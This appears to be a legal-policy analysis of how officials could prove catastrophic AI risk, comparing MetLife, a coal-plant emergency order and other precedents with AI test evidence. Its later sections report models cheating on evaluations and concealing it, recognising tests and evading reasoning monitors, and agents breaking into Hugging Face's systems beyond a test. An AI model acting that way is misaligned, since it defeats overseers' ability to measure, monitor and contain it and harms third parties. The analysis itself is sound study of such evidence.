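The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council place a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Two-thirds of the council's voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary.

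The council examined MetLife, the country's largest life insurer. It feared that if MetLife got into trouble, firms that MetLife owed money to would take losses, and that MetLife might have to sell its investments so quickly that market prices would fall. MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material during the evaluation (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2014). The council proposed the designation in September 2014 and made it final on 18 December.

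The vote was nine to one, with Roy Woodall dissenting. He held the seat that Congress had reserved for an insurance expert and was the only voting member with insurance experience, according to Insurance Journal (2014). *Testimony of S. Roy Woodall, Jr* (Woodall, 2015) states that all the other voting members, apart from the Treasury Secretary, were federal financial regulators. State governments are the main insurance regulators in the United States.

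Woodall criticized the council for not adopting an "activities-based" approach, which means looking for risky activities across an industry instead of singling out a company. Adam Hamm, a state insurance commissioner who sat on the council without a vote, also dissented. *FSOC Accountability* (2015), the record of a U.S. Senate hearing on these designations, reprints both dissents and Woodall's earlier dissent on another insurer, Prudential.

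Congress had guaranteed an insurance expert a vote in the decision, but gave it no more weight than any other member's. The other members knew more than Woodall, the insurance expert, about how a large failure spreads through banks and markets. He was better placed to judge whether policyholders would all try to cash in their policies at once, which could force MetLife to sell its investments. His knowledge was also relevant to how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, a question the council declined to answer.

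MetLife challenged its designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate, but rescinded the designation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she called the council's decision arbitrary and capricious.

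The council assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. Macey (2015), a law professor critical of the council, told Congress that it had refused to consider whether its scenarios were "even remotely likely". The council maintained that the statute sets no standard of likelihood. The wording partly supports this, since "could pose a threat" refers to what might happen if the company were in distress. But how dangerous a company is also depends on how likely it is to fail. Suppose a failure at either of two companies would have a 50% chance of causing a financial crisis, but one company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year and the other a 1-in-50 chance. The second is 20 times as likely to cause a crisis, yet the council's method would treat them alike.

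The council's published guidance called for assessing a company's vulnerability to distress, so Collyer did not need to decide whether every finding under the statute requires an estimate of likelihood. An agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, but the council had departed from its guidance without admitting it. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016) also describes the failure to follow published standards as a central defect.

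The judge also faulted the council's assumptions about damage. The council's guidance had defined a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to significantly harm the broader economy. The council listed how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, but didn't estimate how much they would lose or show how those losses would destabilise markets. Losses can be much smaller than the amount at stake. For example, a bank owed $1 billion by a failed company loses only $50 million if it eventually recovers 95% of the debt.

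Finally, the council had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the US Supreme Court had ruled that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding that it was "appropriate" to regulate emissions from power plants. Dodd-Frank's list of what the council must consider also uses the word "appropriate", and Collyer applied the same reasoning. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) identifies this and the council's failure to follow its guidance as the two grounds for the decision.

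Designation could make the distress the council feared more likely if the cost of the extra regulation weakened MetLife. According to MetLife's brief, its chief executive had told the council in confidence that the company had hired a firm to study the effects of designation, including options for breaking the company up.

The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. The council released Prudential, the last designated insurer, that October. In 2019 it issued new guidance that adopted much of what MetLife and Woodall had wanted. The council would now prefer to look at activities before companies, and would have to assess the likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits before designating a company.

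In 2023, under a different administration, the council removed those requirements. It could do so because it had written them, and Collyer's ruling does not prevent an agency from openly changing its guidance. But she based her reasoning about cost on the statute, so a company designated without any consideration of cost could still make that argument. The council changed its position on likelihood twice between 2014 and 2023, although Congress had not changed the test for designation.

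### The coal plant in Michigan

Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan at the end of May 2025. State regulators and MISO, the region's grid operator, had approved the plan after finding that other sources would more than make up for the lost electricity. A week before the planned closure, the Energy Department ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days.

The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which applies in wartime or when the Secretary of Energy determines that "an emergency exists". The emergency may come from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of facilities to generate it, or "other causes". The Secretary can issue an order without notice or a hearing. The National Law Review counts 21 orders under the section between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short-term crises such as hurricanes and extreme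 cold. It counts 61 in the two years before the ruling.

The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) repeats the department's finding that a shortage of electricity and generating facilities had caused an emergency in parts of the Midwest. The department had cited a presentation by MISO, the regional grid operator, and a reliability assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Yet that assessment found that MISO had "adequate anticipated resources" for peak demand, and the department acknowledged that MISO had obtained enough capacity for the summer. When opponents asked it to reconsider, the department added that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years.

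Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups sued. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit vacated the order on 11 September. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than the states.

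The evidence fell well short of this. The department had shown the "mere possibility" of a shortage, without specifying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it would happen. MISO, Michigan and federal energy regulators all had ways to deal with a shortage if one developed. The five-year forecast was even weaker support, because states and utilities routinely plan for risks that far ahead.

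Under this reading, the response has to be urgent, but the disaster may be years away. The National Law Review describes the court's example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that risks a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. That could be an emergency if the department has reason to believe the state can't or won't act in time.

The court treated the power as a last resort because Congress had left decisions about power plants to the states. It was concerned that the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026). That reading also conflicted with the department's own regulation, which defines an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy" (Benesch, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant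 Retirement*, 2026) and so does not readily cover a plant closure that regulators have spent years planning.

When Judge Pillard asked what limited the Secretary's discretion, the government's lawyer replied that an order needs "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order", according to Inside Climate News. That standard resembles graduated proof. The judges didn't have to decide how much evidence an emergency order requires, because the facts the department alleged would not have amounted to an emergency even if proved.

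The first order had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling, but the department had kept the plant open with further 90-day orders. E&E News' *Judges question coal plant emergency orders* reported four of these further orders by May 2026. According to the National Law Review, the 90-day limit applies only when an order conflicts with environmental laws, and the department can renew the order as often as it deems necessary.

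The court vacated only the first order. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency' to justify keeping a Michigan coal plant open* reported that the plant did not have to close immediately and that keeping it open had cost $259 million. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reported that challenges to the department's other orders had been waiting for the result. A time limit gives little protection if officials can renew an order every 90 days and a court takes more than a year to decide whether the first was lawful.

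The court's reasoning should still make repeated renewals harder to defend. By the time the department issued its fourth order, the states and MISO had had months to prepare for any shortage, which weakens the claim that only the department could act in time. The FRONTIER Act would expressly require a new finding for each renewal.

### A model that helps with a pathogen

Suppose government testers give volunteers without laboratory training a harmless task that requires the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Of those who can use only the internet, 10% succeed, compared with 25% of those who can also use a new AI model. Nobody is known to have misused the model, but an official wants to suspend it. The table shows how the official would probably fare if the law followed each of the four decisions.

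| Decision | Is the test result enough? | What the official would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* | Probably | Little more than a rational explanation of why the help creates a significant risk |
| Benzene | No | That the risk from the model in actual use is more likely than not significant |
| *MetLife* | No | How likely misuse is and how much damage it would do, if the agency's guidance requires this; what a suspension would cost, if the statute makes cost relevant |
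| *Michigan* | No | Why the danger needs action now, and why nobody else will deal with it in time |

*Ethyl* is the official's best precedent. Under its reasoning, even a small chance of an attack might count as danger because a virus could kill so many people, and the official would not need to trace every step from the model's advice to an outbreak. However, the court noted when it upheld the lead rules that the EPA was reducing lead gradually. *Ethyl* is therefore better support for filtering virology questions than for immediately withdrawing the whole model. The rules also applied to every refiner, and the court distinguished such rulemaking from the formal findings that agencies make in individual cases. A judge might expect more rigorous proof before an official singled out one developer.

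The Benzene plurality would probably regard the experiment as a good start, much like the evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. The official would still need to connect the experiment to the model as people use it, with its safeguards on and with the materials an attacker could obtain. The official would not have to wait for deaths, and could make cautious assumptions that reputable biologists support. But if a quick test could show whether the safeguards block the dangerous questions, the official would be unwise to skip it.

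The plurality's two examples are of little help in judging catastrophic risk, because they concern the risk to one person. Suppose an AI model creates a 1% chance each year of an outbreak that kills 10,000 Americans. That averages 100 deaths a year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 3.4 million for each resident. Over 45 years, each resident's risk is roughly 1 in 76,000, far below the one-in-a-thousand risk from petrol vapour and far above the one-in-a-billion risk from chlorinated water. The risk to any one person is much smaller than the industry witness's figure for benzene, but the expected number of deaths each year is 300 times higher. A legislature that borrowed the phrase "significant risk" for AI would need to specify whether it meant the risk to each person or to the whole population.

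*MetLife* would help a developer most if the official assumed that a terrorist had the model and calculated only how many people might die. Misuse is what most needs proving, and the official would have assumed it, as the council assumed MetLife's distress. But the developer's objection would be weaker if the agency had never promised to estimate likelihood, because Collyer relied on the council's own guidance.

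Under *Michigan*, the developer could argue that the official has shown only a possibility, with no known attacker and no date. The official could respond with the nuclear plant example. Even if growing the virus would take three years, the model might provide the crucial advice today, and a later suspension could not undo that. This response fails if the developer can block the advice within hours and agrees to do so, because suspension is a last resort and would then be unnecessary.

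None of these decisions would settle a case under the FRONTIER Act, because each depends on its own statute. The *Ethyl* majority relied partly on Congress having removed a requirement for specific findings, while the FRONTIER Act requires a written finding that includes its factual basis. *Ethyl* also let the EPA count lead from cars on top of the lead that people got from food and paint. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes help that is already publicly available, so the official would have to rely on the difference between 10% and 25%.

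In the Benzene case, OSHA had to show a significant risk because Congress had required workplace standards to be necessary for "safe" employment. The FRONTIER Act refers instead to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which a court could find at a lower probability when the possible harm is enormous. In *Michigan*, the judges had to interpret "emergency" themselves, partly from the states' long control over power plants. The FRONTIER Act includes a broad definition of imminence, so a judge might uphold a suspension over the virus even if no attack could happen for years.

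## What tests of AI models can and cannot prove

An official who suspects that an AI model is catastrophically dangerous will usually start with test results, because models are easy to test and nobody can stage a catastrophe to study it. But test results show only what the model did during the test, and a finding of catastrophic risk also depends on what would happen outside it. The official therefore has to support five claims.

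| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the dangerous task in a test | Repeated runs with a clear scoring method | Proof that it did the task and didn't find a shortcut or remember the answer |
| It could also do so in the world | Laboratory trials with volunteers; attacks on realistic networks | Obstacles that the test left out |
| Someone would use it that way, or the model would act by itself | Intelligence about attackers; past attacks; incidents | Knowledge of what strangers will decide to do |
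| The safeguards would fail | Attempts by skilled testers to get round them | Methods that nobody has invented yet |
| The harm would reach the legal threshold | Records of past disasters; estimates of damage | Comparable cases |

Multiplying the probabilities of the five claims gives the chance of a catastrophe, provided that each probability assumes the claims above it are true. With invented figures of 95%, 50%, 20%, 30% and 10% for one year, the chance is about 0.3%. It would still be about 0.3% if a perfect test raised the 95% to 100%. But if specialists showed that such an attack would reach the legal threshold 50% of the time instead of 10%, the chance would rise to 1.4%. Officials could therefore spend months measuring a model's abilities more precisely and learn little about whether to suspend it.

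Which claim is weakest depends on the kind of danger. For biological weapons, it is usually the claim that someone would use the model for that purpose, because very few people have ever tried to kill with a pathogen and anyone planning to will hide it. For cyberattacks, criminals and spies break into networks every day, so the weakest claim is usually the amount of harm. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, so a cyberattack can pass the $1 billion threshold, but attacks of that size are very rare.

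### A biology trial with almost no successes

AI models outscore experts on some written biology tests, but it is less clear that they help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in versions without safety filters.

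The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

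The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

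Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached each of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, except one. Once the low completion rates became clear, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

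A developer could fairly use the trial to rebut a claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices several times better at this kind of work. Both groups had the internet, so any difference between them would measure what the models added to it. That comparison also suits the American definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information already public.

The trial is much weaker evidence that a current model is safe. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Practised users might also get more from the models used in the trial, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

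An official couldn't use the few successes as proof of danger either. The researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one project, so someone who completed all three central tasks might still be unable to make a weapon.

Trials like this are also slow. The participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time the developers had newer models. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, longer than the 45 days a provisional order lasts under the FRONTIER Act.

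### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests are faster because the model can do the whole task itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for models to break into. In one, The Last Ones, the attacker must steal data from a protected company database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which include stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

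In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no staff looking for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

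AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

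The table compares the two ranges with a well-defended company.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | Well-defended company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate way in | Yes | No | No |
| Automated defences | Few | Yes, but some switched off | Yes |
| Staff who detect and stop intruders | None | None | A security team |
| Where the attack starts | Inside the network | Inside by mistake, without a login | Usually outside |

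A badly configured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked poorly in the simulation. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had no cloud services or real users, and that its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

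These differences make the test easier than a real attack on a careful company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But attackers can choose weaker targets, and Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

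After 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above about 78%. These results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs were against the same one, with the same router mistake. An official would need tests on several networks, built by different people, to claim that a model can break into hardened networks in general.

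The tests provide evidence about how many people could afford such an attack. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz. At that price, an attacker with an unrestricted copy could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. But AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the price does not apply to someone who first has to get past them.

Control of a simulated research company is not a catastrophe, so an official would also have to show that the same skills could, for example, shut down a hospital system or a power grid. A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, comes closer to testing this because it includes the kind of computers that run physical equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. Like the first range, Cooling Tower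 was undefended.

Specialists predicted the results of both the biology trial and the Zero Energy test badly. Biologists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group in the trial to complete the central tasks, five times the actual rate. AISI erred in the other direction, predicting that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because experts have erred in both directions, an official can't correct their predictions by assuming that they exaggerate the danger, or that they underestimate it.

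### One set of runs, three very different scores

A test can also leave unclear what the model did during the test. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

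| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, the same test results could put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below that limit, depending on how an official chose to score the cheating.

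How to score cheating depends on which danger the official is assessing. If the danger comes from a model doing long research projects, cheating should count as failure, because finding the answer key doesn't show that the model can do the research. But if the danger is that a model will exploit weaknesses in the systems around it, cheating is some evidence of that danger, and a score that counts it only as failure hides the evidence. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

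The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to follow published testing methods. Those methods would limit this kind of choice only if they covered cheating before anyone ran the test.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Experts often combine evidence this way, and a court might accept it. But the official record should make clear that this conclusion about risk depends on those scores and the trend, so that a developer doesn't waste its hearing arguing about the time horizon.

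### Why a failed test is weak proof of safety

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task under controlled conditions, the testers know it has the ability, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the way they tested it may have caused the failure.

Testers may not draw out everything a model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model's results often improve when it can process more text while working on a problem, and AISI found that performance on its ranges was still rising at the highest limit it tried. Better software tools or a human assistant could also improve results.

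In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI noted at the time that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model succeeded in May. An official who had cleared Mythos Preview in April because of that failure would have been wrong within weeks.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to its November system card, a safety report on the GPT-6.2 models that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitoring is one of the main ways to catch a model adjusting its behaviour.

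Better behaviour in tests can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such problems, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

The strength of a reassuring result depends on how likely the test was to reveal the danger. In the earlier example of a suspected way round a model's safeguards, a test that would catch a working method 90% of the time found nothing, which cut the official's confidence that the method worked from 30% to about 4%. If the test would catch a working method only half the time, the same result would cut that confidence to about 18%. That is above the 16% needed for a suspension, so the result would not change the decision.

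A developer that wants an official to rely on a model's failure on a test should also report how often the same test exposed abilities deliberately hidden in other models.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

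Unlike a test score, this incident shows directly that the agents could break into a real company, because they acted outside the test. It also shows that AI agents can attack a third party without anyone telling them to, and that OpenAI's containment failed. Officials usually find these three claims hard to support.

The incident is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. Breaking into one company's servers falls far short of the legal threshold for harm. The agents were also taking a test that required them to write attack code, which most users never ask a model to do. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is a much better reason to restrict how a company tests models internally, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, than to withdraw a model from the public.

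An incident also involves particular models, and OpenAI said in August and again in September that GPT-6 Astra was not one of them. To use the incident as evidence against Astra, an official would have to show that Astra had similar tendencies. OpenAI tested for these by giving models the hardest tasks from the same hacking test, with tempting security systems nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The result favours Astra, but the count alone can't show whether Astra would behave as well when it did not suspect a test.

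An official can't tell from a single incident how often such incidents happen without also knowing how many times nothing went wrong. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and that the agents misused their internet access in a small number of those runs. With the exact number, an official could calculate a rate for each model and compare it with the rates for later versions.

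After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. It ran the Zero Energy test with no internet connection. Testing offline protects outsiders, but it can make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, because the model can't look things up or download tools as a real attacker could.

Deliberate attacks are another kind of evidence. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks are good evidence that people will use AI to attack governments. To use them in a finding about one model, an official would have to show that the attackers used that model and would have done less damage with other tools.

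### How developers judge their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both classify their models by thresholds that they wrote themselves. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks that use them;
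- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" this level. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued testing.

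By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts running the assessment, Astra also found new ways to take over a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

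This is strong evidence of ability, but what OpenAI disclosed does not obviously satisfy the first condition, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but says that neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The Zero Energy result in December fits the second condition better, because the models received only a general goal and devised new techniques to reach it, although the target was simulated.

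OpenAI may have applied its threshold loosely because wrongly designating a model as dangerous would hurt the company less than missing a dangerous one. The designation meant tighter controls, and OpenAI still released Astra because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. An official who used the same evidence to take the model away from everyone would impose a much heavier burden, and should expect a court to read the threshold's conditions more strictly.

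OpenAI repeated this pattern with GPT-6.2 in November. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In a test on browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reported that no model solved the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's test. OpenAI released both models with stricter default limits, which made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

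Anthropic judged that its Opus 5.5 model had reached the company's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. Testers can compare a model's advice about a known weapon with what specialists already know. They can't do this for a weapon that nobody has made, so a conclusion that a model can't help with novel weapons is harder to check. The distinction also matters less in American law than in Anthropic's policy, because the legal definition covers any chemical or biological weapon that could cause enough harm. An official would therefore find Anthropic's positive judgment about known weapons more useful than its negative judgment about novel ones.

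Both companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, while a finding of catastrophic risk also needs evidence about misuse, safeguards and the amount of harm. An official could cite a developer's determination that its model has reached a threshold as an admission about the model's abilities, and the developer would struggle to deny it later.

### Why "cannot rule out" is not proof of danger

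OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which meant it would treat the model as dangerous until it had enough evidence that it was not. Putting the burden of proof on safety makes sense for a developer, which can run more tests and loses fairly little by applying stricter controls while it waits.

The same words prove very little when the government has to show danger. Someone who is 10% confident that a model has an ability can't rule it out, but to find by a preponderance of the evidence that the model has it, an official must be more than 50% confident. Between those levels, the cautious statement is true but the finding would be unjustified. Copying OpenAI's August sentence into a suspension order would therefore show only that the model might have the ability.

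A law that accepted "cannot rule out" as proof would also give officials a reason to test poorly, because good tests let them exclude some dangers. A department that ran no tests could exclude none, so it could suspend any advanced model. And if officials treated the phrase as an admission of danger, developers would stop publishing it. The public would then learn about a possible danger only after the company was sure, which in Astra's case was 25 days later.

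The phrase is a better reason to investigate. It could justify demanding access to a model or, if the possible harm were great enough, a brief suspension while testers looked for firmer evidence. OpenAI's 25 days would fit within the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. A government might need longer, because OpenAI already had full access to the model and employed staff who knew it well.

### What a safety case would add

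A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not create a material risk of a catastrophic cyberattack", and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence that someone else can check. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

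Proving safety this way can be simpler than proving danger, because an official needs all five claims to be plausible, while a developer needs only to show that one is very unlikely. The chance of the whole sequence can't exceed the chance of any one step. For older models, a developer could often argue that the model lacked the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy might support that argument, subject to the usual doubts about failed tests. OpenAI can hardly make that argument for GPT-6 Astra, so a safety case for Astra would have to depend mainly on its safeguards.

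OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of getting past the model's own refusals, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower. A safety case would have to show how often a determined attacker gets past all these safeguards together, and whether one trick can defeat several of them.

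A safety case in the official record would show the government exactly what the developer is relying on. With one in the Fable 5 dispute, Commerce could have named the claim that the Amazon researchers' technique disproved, and Anthropic could have replied that other models allowed the same thing. A good safety case also states when it stops applying, for example if someone steals the model or publishes a new jailbreak, so officials would have an agreed reason to look again.

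A safety case can still be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because its writers assumed that decades of safe flying meant the aircraft was safe. AI developers are similarly tempted to start from the conclusion that they can release a model and then look for evidence to support it.

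If an official finds a flaw in a safety case, the developer has failed to prove safety, but the government still hasn't proved danger. A weak argument that filters work, for instance, isn't evidence that anyone can get past them. Officials could set out their own finding in the same form as a safety case, giving the evidence for each of the five claims and saying where they have none. A judge could then see that the government had evidence of, say, 12 successful attacks on a simulated network but no estimate of the damage a real attack would do.

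## How expert and non-expert decision-makers differ

The Secretary of Commerce would decide under the FRONTIER Act, and a federal judge would decide under Anthropic's draft. Neither has to understand AI. How much this matters depends on which part of the finding they are judging.

### Three questions inside one finding

An official who finds a model too dangerous to stay in use has judged what the model can do, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether that risk is acceptable. People who are good at one of these judgments may be no better than anyone else at the others.

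Technical skill matters most for judging what the model can do. A virologist can tell whether the model's instructions for growing a virus would work, or whether a missing step would defeat a beginner. A software engineer can tell whether the model broke into a network or found the password in a file that the testers left behind. Decision-makers without this knowledge have to rely on someone else's judgment.

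A virologist has no special insight into how many people want to release a virus, or whether the police would catch them first. Estimating the chance of harm requires forecasting skill, which includes finding out how often similar events have happened, adjusting for what is different this time, and checking past predictions against what happened. It also requires facts about possible attackers, many of which only intelligence agencies have.

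Technical training does not equip anyone to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death is acceptable in exchange for a model that speeds up medical research. That judgment depends on how much people value the benefits, and the people who bear the risk should be able to vote out whoever accepted it for them. In the symbols used earlier, specialists and forecasters estimate *p*, while a legislature or an official answerable to voters sets *t*. The European court in *Pfizer* divided these tasks in much the same way.

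Technical choices can hide judgments about acceptable risk, so the division between expert and non-expert decisions is not always clean. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Someone who picks the higher figure "to be safe" has decided that missing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a harmless one. Experts can limit this problem by reporting both figures and explaining why they differ.

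### Five ways to divide the work

Governments have tried or considered several ways of combining experts with other decision-makers.

| Design | Members | What the experts control | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | Outside doctors and scientists, with patient, community and industry representatives | Nothing; their votes are advice | The FDA |
| Drug scheduling | Health officials evaluate a drug and law enforcement officials decide whether to control it | Scientific and medical matters, plus a veto over new controls | The Attorney General |
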